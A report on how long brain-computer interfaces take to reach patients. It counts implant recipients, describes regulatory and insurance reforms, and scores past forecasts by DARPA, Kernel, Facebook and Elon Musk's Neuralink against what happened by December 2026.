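University trials can stay at the feasibility stage for much longer. One in San Francisco, which tests surface electrodes for restoring speech and movement, began in November 2018. It was still an early feasibility study when it supplied the data for *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, which came from three participants and were collected up to November 2025. Such trials produce much of the field's science, but their length is a poor guide to how fast a well-funded company could go.

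More competitors are on the way in China. In July 2026, Shanghai's NeuroXess began a trial that it hopes will lead to approval of a fully implanted wireless device. Nearly 20 hospitals are taking part.

### How many people have received an implant

In *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025), Dohle, Swanson and colleagues counted 80 people worldwide who had received implanted brain-computer interfaces, based on a search that ended in December 2024. They found 57 in published studies and 23 through conference talks, company announcements and emails with researchers. They excluded cochlear implants and electrodes that surgeons place only briefly, so the 37 people who had tried Precision's device do not belong in the total.

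The number has grown quickly since then. Yicai Global reported in December 2026 that about 120 people in China had lived with an implanted BCI for more than a month, and Neuralink has implanted more than 30. Adding these to the 80 gives about 230. Some people are counted more than once, mostly among the 23 unpublished cases, so the three groups together probably include between 200 and 230 people. Counting newer participants in other trials would raise the total slightly. By comparison, more than 200,000 people in the United States alone had benefited from cochlear implants by 2019.

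Many of the 200 or so recipients got their implants within the past two years, so most of what researchers know about long-term safety comes from an even smaller group.

### What takes the time

Recruitment is slow because few people are both eligible and able to take part. BrainGate added fewer than one person a year even with seven clinical sites. Many candidates are seriously ill, and six of BrainGate's 14 participants died of their underlying disease while enrolled. Until October 2026, Paradromics could recruit only people who lived within a four-hour drive of a study site.

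Surgery on ill people also produces complications that researchers have to investigate. Rubin and colleagues recorded 68 adverse events related to the BrainGate device in 14 people. About half were skin problems around the incision or connector. Six were serious, including seizures in two people a few days after surgery. None of the 68 led to death, permanent disability or removal of the implant, and nobody had an infection inside the skull. That is a good record for an experimental device, but 14 people are too few to rule out a rare complication.

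A company can finish the operations sooner by hiring more surgeons, but it cannot shorten the follow-up. One BrainGate participant developed prolonged seizures more than 18 months after surgery, which a one-year study would have missed. Doctors never found the cause, and the seizures started in a different part of the brain from the implant.

Hardware problems also take time to appear. In one early participant, the wiring inside the connector failed within six months, and the team traced the fault to how the devices had been sterilised. Replacing an implant also carries risks. When surgeons removed one participant's array, a small piece of the brain's surface came away with it. She had no noticeable after-effects and went home the next day.

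Researchers also have not agreed on how to measure a trial's success. Dohle and colleagues found that only 17.9% of 112 studies assessed a clinical outcome, such as a standard test of hand function. Most measured how accurately the decoder worked or how well the participant performed a set task. Before a pivotal trial starts, the company and the regulator must agree on its main outcome, and the FDA has noted the lack of a suitable one for BCIs.

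Companies have to pay their staff throughout this process, and Cyberkinetics failed because it couldn't raise sums that today's investors would consider small. Chinese BCI companies raised 9.5 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) between January and mid-September 2026, according to Yicai Global. That is nearly four times as much as in all of 2025. Some of the new investors can also wait longer for a return. Liu reports that a Chinese state venture fund with preliminary agreements to invest in BCIs has a lifespan of 20 years, long enough to cover the 14-year median. Better funding removes the problem that stopped BrainGate in 2008, and is one reason to expect today's companies to do better than the historical record.

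Even after a device is approved, insurers may not cover it. Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, takes about five years to decide on national coverage of a novel device, according to Paradromics, which wants faster payment for devices like its own. Of 64 novel technologies that American regulators authorised between 2016 and 2019, 44% obtained at least some Medicare coverage. Coverage is also a problem in China, where public insurance did not cover the NEO implant when it was approved. The total cost of a NEO implant is estimated at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or roughly $41,000 to $69,000.

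### Which steps regulators have shortened

China has gone furthest in running steps in parallel. A year before NEO's approval, its health insurance agency created three billing categories for BCI procedures. The agency gave NEO an insurance code within 48 hours of the approval, although a code is only the first step towards reimbursement. The regulator, the NMPA, promised closer contact between applicants and reviewers under its special procedure for innovative devices in its *Announcement on Measures to Support Innovation in High-End Medical Devices* (2025), and said it would help to draw up policies supporting BCIs.

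The United States began a similar reform in April 2026. Under a scheme called RAPID, Medicare would publish a proposed coverage decision the day the FDA authorises a qualifying device. Patients could then be covered within about two months of approval, instead of waiting a year or more.

The FDA has also made trials easier to run. In August 2026, it let participants in the Paradromics study connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate permission for each device, according to Shryock (2026), in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface*. Two months later, it lifted the four-hour limit on participants' travel, so Paradromics can now consider eligible people from anywhere in the country.

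These changes save time on recruitment, paperwork and payment, but not on follow-up. For a device like NeuroPace's, they could save the most time in the four years between the end of the main data collection and approval.

### From paralysed patients to healthy users

Regulators approve a device for a particular group of people, and extending that approval to another group usually takes new evidence and more time. The FDA approved deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease five years after approving it for essential tremor, although both treatments use similar equipment. Children waited two years longer than adults for cochlear implants.

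The history of cochlear implants gives enthusiasts some support. Once the devices had been shown to work, doctors began offering them to people with more remaining hearing. Brain implants could spread from severe to milder paralysis in the same way. But people with milder paralysis would still be patients trying to regain lost movement, and cochlear implants have not become a product for people who hear well, even after decades of wider use.

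The benefits that justify the risk for a paralysed person would not apply to a healthy one. A company would have to show in a trial that its implant improved healthy people's abilities, which no implant has yet done, and that the improvement was worth the surgery. Musk has talked about offering implants to people with no health problems, but Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* describes that use as further off.

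American doctors may legally use an approved device for an unapproved purpose, so a few healthy people might get an implant without a new FDA decision. But the maker could not advertise it for that purpose, insurers probably would not pay, and surgeons would have to justify opening a healthy person's skull.

A company that wanted to sell an implant for enhancement could not use either of the faster routes. Humanitarian exemptions are for rare conditions, and RAPID is limited to devices in an FDA programme for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating illness.

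## Government and company targets from 2002 to 2021

While Kurzweil was making his forecasts, governments and companies also published targets for brain interfaces, usually backed by money and staff. The main ones came from a US government report in 2002, DARPA (the US military's research agency), the start-up Kernel and Facebook. Most were goals rather than sincere forecasts, though the 2002 report and a survey of its contributors come closer to forecasts.

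| Target | Set | Deadline | Money | Result in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband brain-machine interfaces transform factories, driving and war | 2002 | 2022 | None attached | Overdue, delay ratio at least 1.2 |
| The same, by the contributors' median estimate | 2005 | 2030 | None attached | Open |
| DARPA: wireless memory implant tested in patients | 2014 | 2018 | Up to $40 million | Overdue, at least 3.1 |
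| Kernel: memory implant | 2016 | None | $100 million pledged | Abandoned, no score |
| DARPA: implant linked to a million neurons | 2016 | 2020 or 2021 | Up to $60 or $65 million | Overdue, at least 2.7 or 2.0 |
| Facebook: 100 words per minute from the brain without surgery | 2017 | 2019 | Not published | Overdue, at least 4.8 |
| Kernel: a headset in every American home | 2021 | 2030 | About $110 million raised by 2021 | Open |

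### The 2002 report on converging technologies

*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* came out of a workshop that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce held in December 2001. It listed twenty benefits that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science might together bring within about twenty years. One was a fast, broadband link between brain and machine that would "transform work in factories, control automobiles, ensure military superiority" and allow new sports and art forms.

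By the end of 2022, at most 80 people had ever received an implanted BCI, and no industry or army relied on one. Biological and engineering problems partly explain why the targets were missed, but healthy people also had little reason to buy an implant. For example, a healthy driver can already steer a car by hand and would gain little from brain surgery.

The contributors soon became more cautious. In *Survey of NBIC Applications*, William Sims Bainbridge (2005) asked 26 contributors to that report and its two successors when 76 applications would be substantially achieved. Their median for the broadband link was 2030, eight years later than the original horizon. They also gave 2030 for devices wired to the nervous system that significantly enhance the senses, movement and thinking. They put control of weapons by thought at 2045 and memory enhancement at 2050. Of the 76 applications, they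 rated thought-controlled weapons the least beneficial to humanity, at 4.5 out of 10.

Most of those dates are still in the future. The panel expected brain monitoring and biofeedback to assess how students learn and improve their attention in 2025. A year after that date, schools do not routinely use either. The panel was far too pessimistic about reading DNA, however. It expected sequencing each person's genome to become affordable in 2035, but laboratories were selling whole-genome sequencing for about $1,000 by 2016. In the same sentence, the panel also predicted a full understanding of how genes affect human performance, which nobody has.

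The 2002 report produced no device. Its survey is the most useful part for judging forecasts, because it recorded a group's median date rather than one enthusiast's. The group was still selected, though. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes the contributors as mostly experts from government laboratories, universities and companies, and people who write for a report on human enhancement probably expect more of enhancement than their colleagues do.

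### DARPA's memory implant

DARPA's Restoring Active Memory programme had the narrower aim of developing and testing wireless, fully implantable devices for soldiers and others who had lost memory through brain injury or disease, according to the agency's *Restoring Active Memory Program Poised to Launch* (2014). Over four years, the University of Pennsylvania could receive up to $22.5 million, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) up to $15 million and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory up to $2.5 million. UCLA planned to implant a device a tenth the size of existing ones in the brains of patients with traumatic brain injury.

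The four years ended in July 2018 without such an implant. The two best-known experiments, both published that year, instead used electrodes that doctors had temporarily placed in epilepsy patients to locate their seizures.

The Pennsylvania group tried to stimulate the brain when it was about to fail to store a word. *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) describes tests in 25 patients, who studied lists of 12 nouns, did some arithmetic as a distraction and then recalled as many words as they could. Software used at least three such sessions to learn which patterns of each patient's brain activity preceded remembering and which preceded forgetting. In later sessions, it estimated the chance of recall as each word appeared and triggered half a second of stimulation if the estimate fell below 50%. The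 stimulator stayed off during some lists for comparison.

Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the odds of recalling a word by a factor of 1.18 (P = 0.04), and recall rose by 15% in relative terms. These patients had remembered about 26% of words in the earlier sessions, so the gain was roughly four percentage points, or half a word on a list of twelve. When other areas were stimulated, recall fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant. The software's predictions were also weak, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

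The other team tried to imitate the brain's own signals. Robert Hampson of Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and colleagues recorded neurons in two connected parts of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, while patients memorised images. They fitted a mathematical model that predicted CA1 firing from CA3 firing, then used it to calculate the CA1 pattern in real time and delivered that pattern as small pulses of current. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) called this the first successful use of such a system in humans. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) put the improvement at 35 to 37% over baseline. That is more than twice the improvement in the Pennsylvania study, but the two studies used different tasks and comparisons, and this one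 was a pilot.

Follow-up work has supported the first result better than the second. Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues (2023), in *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, reported on 47 patients, 33 of whom were not in the 2018 paper. Well-timed stimulation again improved recall (P = 0.01). A labelling error had scrambled the software's training for 13 of the patients, so they received stimulation at effectively random moments, and their memory did not improve. These patients made a useful control group, although they were not randomly assigned. The benefit appeared only when the electrodes lay close to white matter, the fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. The same group did both studies, so the replication is not independent.

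Hampson's group has since tested a different method. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), Roeder, She and colleagues gave 14 patients fixed stimulation patterns for five kinds of image, such as animals or tools. Performance changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, and it improved in almost twice as many of these as it worsened. Nearly all the improvement came in people whose memory was already impaired and who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. The seven patients with intact memory gained little, which is discouraging for using the technique in healthy people.

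Biology was the main obstacle. NeuroPace's seizure implant was already on the market, so a device of this general type could be built, but the teams had no reliable account of where, when and how to stimulate the brain. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists earlier experiments in which stimulating the hippocampus impaired memory, and others in which stimulating the fornix, a bundle of fibres leading out of it, improved memory. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026) still calls memory implants "largely exploratory", because scientists do not fully understand how human memory works.

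*Prostheses for the will* (2014) suggested that hippocampal prostheses might be ready for the human brain "in the next 5 years". Whether this forecast came true depends on what counts as an implant. Hampson's experiment met it a year early if a model running on external computers through temporary electrodes is enough. If the forecast meant a device that a patient could take home, it is overdue, with a delay ratio of at least 2.4.

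### Kernel's change from implants to headsets

Bryan Johnson, who made a fortune from the payments company Braintree, founded Kernel in 2016 to turn this research into a product and pledged $100 million of his own money. Kernel's first chief scientist was Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California, a co-author of the Hampson paper. The company planned to use its memory implant first to treat people with memory loss and eventually to enhance healthy minds, but it set no firm date, so the plan cannot be scored as a forecast.

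Berger left within about a year, and Kernel dropped the memory implant, judging it too far off to build a business on. By 2020 it had given up surgery altogether. Its new headset, Flow, shines pulses of near-infrared light through the skull and measures how much returns to detect changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Busy brain areas draw more oxygenated blood, so Flow provides a slow, indirect measure of brain activity, but it cannot stimulate neurons or write memories.

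The immediate problem with Kernel's implant was commercial. The biology was not ready either, but Kernel never tested the implant far enough for that to stop it. A company with one wealthy backer would have had to pay for years of basic research, and then for trials as long as NeuroPace's, before its first sale. Headsets offered earlier revenue. Kernel began shipping them to research customers in 2021 at about $50,000 each. By then it had raised about $110 million, roughly half of it from Johnson.

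Johnson then said he wanted to cut the price to that of a smartphone and put a headset in every American household by 2030. The outcome is not yet known. Meeting the target would take well over 100 million headsets in four years, and ordinary families would need a reason to want one.

### A million neurons in a cubic centimetre

DARPA's *Bridging the Bio-Electronic Divide* (2016) announced Neural Engineering System Design, a four-year programme to build an implant no larger than one cubic centimetre that could communicate individually with up to a million neurons. Approved interfaces at the time had about 100 channels, each combining signals from tens of thousands of neurons. Phillip Alvelda, the programme's manager, compared these interfaces to two supercomputers talking through an old 300-baud modem.

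The announcement gives the budget as up to $65 million, while an archived copy gives $60 million. The call for proposals, which BRAIN Initiative's *NESD* (2016) reproduces, specified a complete system that could record from more than a million neurons and stimulate more than 100,000 in the parts of the human cortex that handle sight, hearing or touch.

Counted from the announcement, the four years ended in January 2020. DARPA did not award the contracts until July 2017, so a more generous count ends in July 2021. No team had reached a million neurons by either date, and none has since. The plan had also become more modest by the time work began. DARPA's *Towards a High-Resolution, Implantable Neural Interface* (2017) describes a first year of work on animals and cultured cells, and a second phase of further basic studies and early talks with the FDA about eventual safety tests in people.

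Six teams took part. The target was hard to meet because an electrode has to sit within about a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron to pick up its spikes, so reaching a million neurons individually means filling the tissue with electrodes or using something else. Brown University proposed scattering up to 100,000 wireless sensors, each smaller than a millimetre, over or into the cortex. In 2021, its team published a test of 48 sensors in a rat. Three other teams planned to use light, and at least two of their designs relied on altering neurons to respond to light or emit it, which would require doctors to modify cells in a patient's brain.

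Paradromics, the only company among the six, chose dense bundles of fine wires. Its Argo system had more than 65,500 channels and could carry 26 gigabits of data per second, according to TechNewsLit (2020). One of the company's scientists called it ten times better than the next best system. The team recorded from a sheep's cortex with more than 30,000 channels. In rats, it recorded 791 neurons through 1,300 wires. At that rate, all of Argo's channels together would have recorded about 40,000 neurons, 4% of DARPA's target.

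Argo was a laboratory instrument and far from being an implant. At its data rate per channel, a million channels would produce about 400 gigabits per second. A device the size of two stacked nickels would have to send all that data through the skull or compress it first, and both use power, which heats the brain. The main barriers were physical limits on space, power and heat. Four years and $65 million were not nearly enough to reach a million channels within those limits, though the limits do not make it impossible.

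The programme still did more for the field than its score reflects. Columbia University's team later built a thin, wireless chip with 65,536 electrodes that lies on the cortex, although it can record through only 1,024 of them at once. Paradromics used its experience with Argo to develop a smaller implant, Connexus, and aimed to have a clinical version by 2023. Connexus missed that date by a small margin for this field, with a delay ratio of about 1.4 if the brief test during surgery in 2025 counts and somewhat more if only the long-term implants do.

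### Facebook's plan for typing without surgery

In April 2017, Regina Dugan, a former DARPA director who ran Facebook's hardware laboratory, announced an even faster schedule. She said her team would build a system within two years to show that people could type 100 words per minute directly from the brain's speech areas. The system would not require surgery, and Facebook eventually wanted a wearable device it could mass-produce. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, made much the same comparison as Alvelda, saying that speech carries about as much data as a 1980s modem.

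Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, cites Facebook's plan as an example of the common assumption that the mind is fast and the body holds it back. Whether that is true matters less here than whether a device outside the skull could read speech at all. Facebook, like Kernel, chose to measure brain activity with light. Bone and tissue scatter light, which blurs the image. The change in blood oxygen also takes several seconds to peak after neurons fire. At 100 words per minute, a new word begins every 0.6 seconds, so the signals from about eight words would overlap. Faster optical signals exist, but they are very faint when measured from outside the head. The target therefore failed because of both the physics of light and the biology of blood flow.

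Facebook also paid for research with implants, in Edward Chang's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. In 2019, Chang's team decoded some of what three epilepsy patients heard and said in a simple question-and-answer exchange. In July 2021, the team reported that a man who had been unable to speak since a stroke could produce sentences from a vocabulary of 50 words, at about 15 words per minute. This was a landmark for paralysed people, but even with electrodes lying directly on the brain, the system ran at less than a sixth of the speed that Facebook wanted from outside the skull. The man with ALS, whose electrodes are inside his cortex, has also fallen short of that speed, averaging 56 words per minute.

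Facebook ended its work on a headset for decoding speech the same month. It promised to release its software and share its prototypes with other researchers, and said that a wrist-worn sensor could reach the market sooner. It had prepared for the change in 2019 by buying CTRL-labs, a start-up that made such sensors, for a reported $500 million or more. The headset had potential customers, since anyone who types on a phone might want a faster way, but Facebook saw the wrist sensor as an easier way to reach some of them.

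The wristband detects the electrical activity of muscles without surgery, and this signal is far stronger than anything light can detect through the skull. The company, by then called Meta, began selling the wristband together with a pair of display glasses for $799 in September 2025. Meta's researchers reported that year that people wearing a research version could write about 21 words per minute by moving their fingers as if holding a pen. That is slower than many people type on a phone. Even a faster version would not meet the 2017 target, because the signal comes from the muscles rather than the brain.

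## Elon Musk's forecasts for Neuralink

Kernel and Facebook both turned away from brain surgery, but Neuralink continued with it and has put its implant into patients. Elon Musk founded the company in 2016 with eight scientists and engineers. The implant is about the size of a coin and sits in the skull. A robot inserts its 64 flexible threads, each thinner than a hair, into the cortex. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes in total. Musk's long-term aim is to join people with AI, which he sees as a way to protect them from it, but most of his forecasts that give dates are about medical products.

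Musk's earliest forecasts for Neuralink come from an interview in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, published in April 2017. He said Neuralink aimed to bring a product for severe brain injuries, such as those from strokes or cancer, to market in about four years. He thought people with no disability could use the technology in about eight to ten years, but said this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked in people with disabilities.

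| Forecast | Made | Occasion | Deadline | Result in December 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product on sale for severe brain injuries | April 2017 | Interview | April 2021 | Overdue | At least 2.4 |
| Usable by people with no disability | April 2017 | Interview | April 2027 | Open | None |
| First human implant | July 2019 | Company presentation | December 2020 | Late (January 2024) | 3.1 |
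| First human implant | May 2020 | Podcast | May 2021 | Late | 3.7 |
| First human trials | February 2021 | Tweet | December 2021 | Late | 3.3 |
| First human trials | December 2021 | Public remarks | December 2022 | Late | 2.0 |
| First human implant | April 2022 | Interview | December 2022 | Late | 2.5 |
| First human implant | November 2022 | Company presentation | May 2023 | Late | 2.3 |
| FDA permission for human trials | November 2022 | Company presentation | June 2023 | Correct (May 2023) | 0.9 |
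| First Blindsight vision implants | June 2025 | Talk | June 2026 | Overdue | At least 1.5 |
| High-volume production and almost fully automated surgery | December 2025 | Post on X | December 2026 | Open | None |
| Telepathy implant approved, 2,000 surgeries and $100 million a year | 2025 | Investor documents | December 2029 | Open | None |
| Blindsight on sale, 10,000 surgeries and over $500 million a year | 2025 | Investor documents | December 2030 | Open | None |
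| 20,000 surgeries and $1 billion a year | 2025 | Investor documents | December 2031 | Open | None |

Nine of these forecasts have come due, and one came true on time. The 2017 product forecast may be even further from success than its ratio suggests, because Neuralink's most advanced trial is for people paralysed by ALS, which is not among the injuries Musk named. Approval for ALS would fulfill that forecast only if it is read loosely.

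### Six forecasts for one operation

Musk made six forecasts for the first human implant or trial, two of them with the same deadline. He made the first on 16 July 2019, when Neuralink unveiled its threads and robot in San Francisco. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that Musk hoped to have the device "in a human patient before the end of next year". That gave Neuralink 17.5 months, until 31 December 2020. Surgeons implanted the device in the first patient on 28 January 2024, 54.4 months after the presentation and 37 months after the deadline. The delay ratio is 54.4 ÷ 17.5, or 3.1.

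*Factbox-Elon Musk's missed deadlines for FDA approval of Neuralink brain-chip trials* (Levy, 2023) describes this target as regulatory approval for human trials. The FDA gave that approval on 25 May 2023, 46.3 months after the presentation, so on this reading the ratio is 2.6.

In May 2020, Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that he thought Neuralink could implant a person in less than a year. McBride (2020) pointed out in *Elon Musk's brain company plans a big reveal on Friday* that this was a modest claim. Surgeons already put electrodes into the brain fairly routinely to treat Parkinson's disease and epilepsy, and a former DARPA official estimated that about 200,000 people had some kind of neurotechnology in their brains. Neuralink could implant a person without a scientific breakthrough if it had a device safe enough to test and permission to test it.

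Musk moved the date again in February 2021, when he tweeted that human trials might begin later that year "if things go well". About ten months later, he said "next year", according to Futurism. In April 2022, he said the company was "aspirationally" aiming for a first implant by the end of that year.

On 30 November 2022, Musk told an audience at a company event that he expected the device to be in a person in six months. The operation took place 14 months later, 2.3 times as long as he had forecast. But Popular Science's *Elon Musk hopes humans will be testing Neuralink brain implants* described the forecast as depending on FDA approval, and Reuters' *U.S. regulators rejected Elon Musk's bid to test brain chips in humans* reported it as a forecast that the approval itself would come in spring 2023. Musk was right about the approval, which came a few weeks before the end of that season,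 even though three Neuralink employees had told Reuters in March that they doubted the company could resolve the FDA's concerns quickly.

### Where the 54 months went

Regulators caused less of the delay than Musk's conditions might suggest. Reuters found that Neuralink did not ask the FDA for permission until early 2022, about two and a half years after the 2019 presentation. By then, the deadlines he had set in 2019, 2020 and February 2021 had passed, so a faster FDA review could not have made those forecasts come true.

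The FDA rejected the application. Current and former employees told Reuters that the agency had listed dozens of problems. It was most concerned that the lithium battery might fail, that the threads might move to other parts of the brain, and that surgeons might not be able to remove the device without damaging tissue. The FDA approved about two-thirds of such device applications at the first attempt. Neuralink took a little over a year to satisfy the agency, then eight more months to get an ethics board's approval, recruit a patient and operate.

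One source described a meeting in late 2020 or early 2021, around the time the first deadline expired, at which Musk shouted until about 2 a.m. about slow progress with regulators. When executives told him his timeline was unrealistic, he replied that he would make the FDA understand the need for speed.

It is hard to tell how many of the six forecasts were sincere. Musk said "we hope" in 2019, and TechCentral reported that the target was "aspirational" even then. Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk-backed Neuralink unveils brain-implant technology* (2019) reported that the event was meant to attract new staff, which gave him a reason to sound ambitious. In his February 2021 tweet, Musk wrote only that trials "might" start. The May 2020 and November 2022 statements are most clearly expectations, with ratios of 3.7 and 2.3.

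Neuralink's internal plans were no more cautious. In an undated document seen by Reuters, the company hoped the FDA would let it test the implant in ten people by December 2021. Another document, from autumn 2022, gave 7 March 2023 as the expected date of permission, which was earlier than the date Musk gave in public. So Musk was probably not inventing early dates for his audience, though Neuralink may have set ambitious internal deadlines to make its staff work faster.

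### Whether forecasts improve as the event gets closer

Musk's six forecasts were late by 37, 33, 25, 13, 13 and 8 months. The delays could not have grown, because all six forecasts were for the same operation and none of his deadlines was earlier than the one before. The shrinking delays are therefore not evidence that his forecasting improved.

The ratios of the time needed to the time Musk allowed are a better test. In order, they are 3.1, 3.7, 3.3, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.3. The last three are lower than the first three, but six months before his final deadline, Musk was still allowing less than half the time the company needed.

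Falling ratios don't prove that a forecaster is learning, either. Suppose someone announces every January that an event is a year away, and it happens three years after the first announcement. The three forecasts have ratios of 3, 2 and 1, although the forecaster said the same thing each time. Musk usually forecasts about a year or less, which would produce some of the same pattern.

Musk's six forecasts also all concern the same operation, so they are closer to one case than to six. If the FDA had accepted the application in early 2022, all six ratios would have been lower, and Musk might never have made the last two forecasts. Testing whether he becomes more accurate as events approach would require a series of separate events, and Neuralink has completed very few so far.

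### From the first patient to more than 30

The FDA permitted Neuralink's human trial in May 2023, but the company did not say what conditions applied or when the trial would begin (Fortune, 2023). The first patient was Noland Arbaugh, a 29-year-old paralysed from the shoulders down by a diving accident. Within two months of receiving the implant, he could move a cursor well enough to play chess in a public demonstration.

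Most of the threads then came out of Arbaugh's brain. He later said that 85% of them, about 54 of the 64, had completely detached because his brain had moved about three times as much as Neuralink expected. This left fewer electrodes that could pick up signals from neurons. Neuralink changed its software to make better use of the remaining signals and recovered much of the lost performance. The FDA had worried that threads might travel to other parts of the brain. These threads pulled out of the tissue instead, but both problems arise because fine wires are hard to anchor in a soft, moving organ.

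With the FDA's agreement, Neuralink changed the surgery for its second patient, in August 2024. The surgeons reduced brain movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. That patient reported no retraction. Neuralink had a plausible fix within seven months, though one good result could not show how reliable it was.

The implant has clear benefits for some participants. Bradford Smith, the first participant with ALS, had used an eye-tracking device that worked best in the dark, which kept him away from sunlight and brightly lit rooms. In ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice*, he said he had been "stuck in a dark room". With the implant, he can communicate outdoors.

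| Date | Participants |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 1 |
| August 2024 | 2 |
| June 2025 | 7 |
| September 2025 | 12 |
| January 2026 | 21 |
| November 2026 | More than 30 |

Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people in under three years, which is fast for this field. The BrainGate trials took 17 years to reach 14 people. Neuralink has also expanded to Canada and Britain. *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*, from the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, describes the British trial as an early feasibility study.

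However, recruitment does not seem to have accelerated in 2026. Neuralink added nine participants between September 2025 and January 2026, about two a month. If "more than 30" means 31 to 35, it added only 10 to 14 in the next ten months, just over one a month. The company may have slowed recruitment while it prepared for its larger trial, so these figures are not evidence of a lack of demand.

### What the LINK trial allows

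Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that it could begin LINK, its pivotal trial in people with severe paralysis from ALS. The trial has no results yet, and the FDA cannot approve the implant for sale without them.

Neuralink still has to recruit and screen participants, operate on them, follow them up, analyse the data and submit an application, which the FDA can reject or send back with questions. Silverman notes that even a successful trial would not guarantee approval. The company's announcement did not give the number of participants, the length of the trial or an expected end date.

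Durability may be one of the harder questions to settle. In 2020, Matt Angle, head of Neuralink's competitor Paradromics, told McBride that the only way to test whether something lasts ten years is to wait ten years. The FDA prefers that hard-to-remove devices last at least that long, and McBride reported that the flexible polymers Neuralink was then using were unlikely to do so. Neuralink's longest-serving implant has been in place for less than three years. Engineers can age materials artificially, but Arbaugh's threads failed because of how his brain moved, which testing the materials alone would not have revealed.

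The FDA's "breakthrough device" label is even further from approval. It gives a company faster feedback from the agency during development. About 750 devices had the label by early 2023. Neuralink got it for its main implant in July 2020, nearly three years before the FDA allowed the company to test that implant in people.

### Blindsight

Neuralink's second product, Blindsight, is meant to give blind people some sight. A camera captures an image, a processor turns it into a pattern of electrical pulses, and an implant delivers them to the visual cortex. The user sees spots of light called phosphenes. The system bypasses the eyes and optic nerves, so it could in principle help people who have lost both.

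In June 2025, Musk told an audience at Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, that Blindsight, Neuralink's visual implant, would first be implanted in humans in "the next six to 12 months". He said that it already worked in monkeys and that one monkey had had a visual implant for about three years. The deadline passed in June 2026, and AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*, which traced the forecast to that talk, found no public report of a human implant by 11 October 2026. Nearly 18 months have passed since the forecast, so its ratio of elapsed to forecast time is at least 1.5.

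The date of the original statement matters because old promises circulate as new ones. In September 2026, someone on X posted the clip from the Y Combinator talk as if Musk had just said it, and the post got more than a million views. Anyone who dated the forecast from that post would set its deadline at September 2027 and treat the forecast as still open.

Musk's latest statements don't include a date. In November 2026 he said that Blindsight was ready "from an engineering standpoint" and was waiting for regulators (Edwards, 2026, *Elon Musk says Neuralink's Blindsight device is ready to restore sight*). On 3 December he said that the first implant was coming soon (Delgado, 2026, *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*), which is too vague to score. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) is more specific and forecasts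 that the operation will most likely happen before the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away.

Nothing suggests that a first visual implant is beyond Neuralink, because other teams have done similar operations. In October 2026, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced that a third blind patient had received a wireless visual-cortex implant that the Illinois Institute of Technology had spent almost thirty years developing. The developers compare its images to the view through the holes of a colander (Laws, 2026, *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*). The implant is meant to help with tasks that need some vision, but it will not let people recognise a face, read or give up a cane.

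Musk has said that Blindsight's resolution will be low at first but might eventually exceed normal human vision. He gave no date for that. An early success would therefore fulfill his forecast of a first implant but provide little evidence that the device could eventually exceed normal vision.

Some blind people may be able to get a different implant sooner than Blindsight. Science Corp received approval in July 2026 to sell an eye implant in Europe, according to *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale* (Landymore, 2026). Blindsight, which goes in the brain, could still help people whose eyes or optic nerves are too damaged for an eye implant.

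### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

On 31 December 2025, Musk wrote on X that Neuralink would start "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to an "almost entirely automated surgical procedure". The deadline is the end of this month. He did not say how many devices count as high volume, so people could disagree about whether the first part came true. Neuralink might also be making implants that nobody has received yet. But it implants one or two people a month, so it has no obvious use for high-volume production, and it has not announced that this production has started.

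The forecast about automated surgery is easier to check. The robot already inserts the threads, so the forecast will come true only if machines take over most of the remaining work, such as opening the skull and fixing the implant in place. Musk has wanted this since 2017, when he told Wait But Why that a shortage of neurosurgeons would otherwise limit the number of operations. He compared the machine he had in mind to the ones used for Lasik eye surgery. Scientific American reported in 2019 that experts thought such a procedure was a long way off. There is no public sign yet that Neuralink has switched to one.

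Musk's 2017 forecast for people with no disability runs out in April 2027. Read strictly, it requires that healthy people be able to buy the implant, though a generous reading might accept a single healthy person using it in a trial. Neither has happened, and LINK is only for people with severe paralysis. Neuralink would need separate permission to operate on a healthy volunteer, and the remaining four months are almost certainly too short to get it. Musk did make the forecast conditional on regulators and on results in patients, but if such conditions excused a miss, almost no forecast about a medical device could be wrong.

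### The targets for 2029 to 2031

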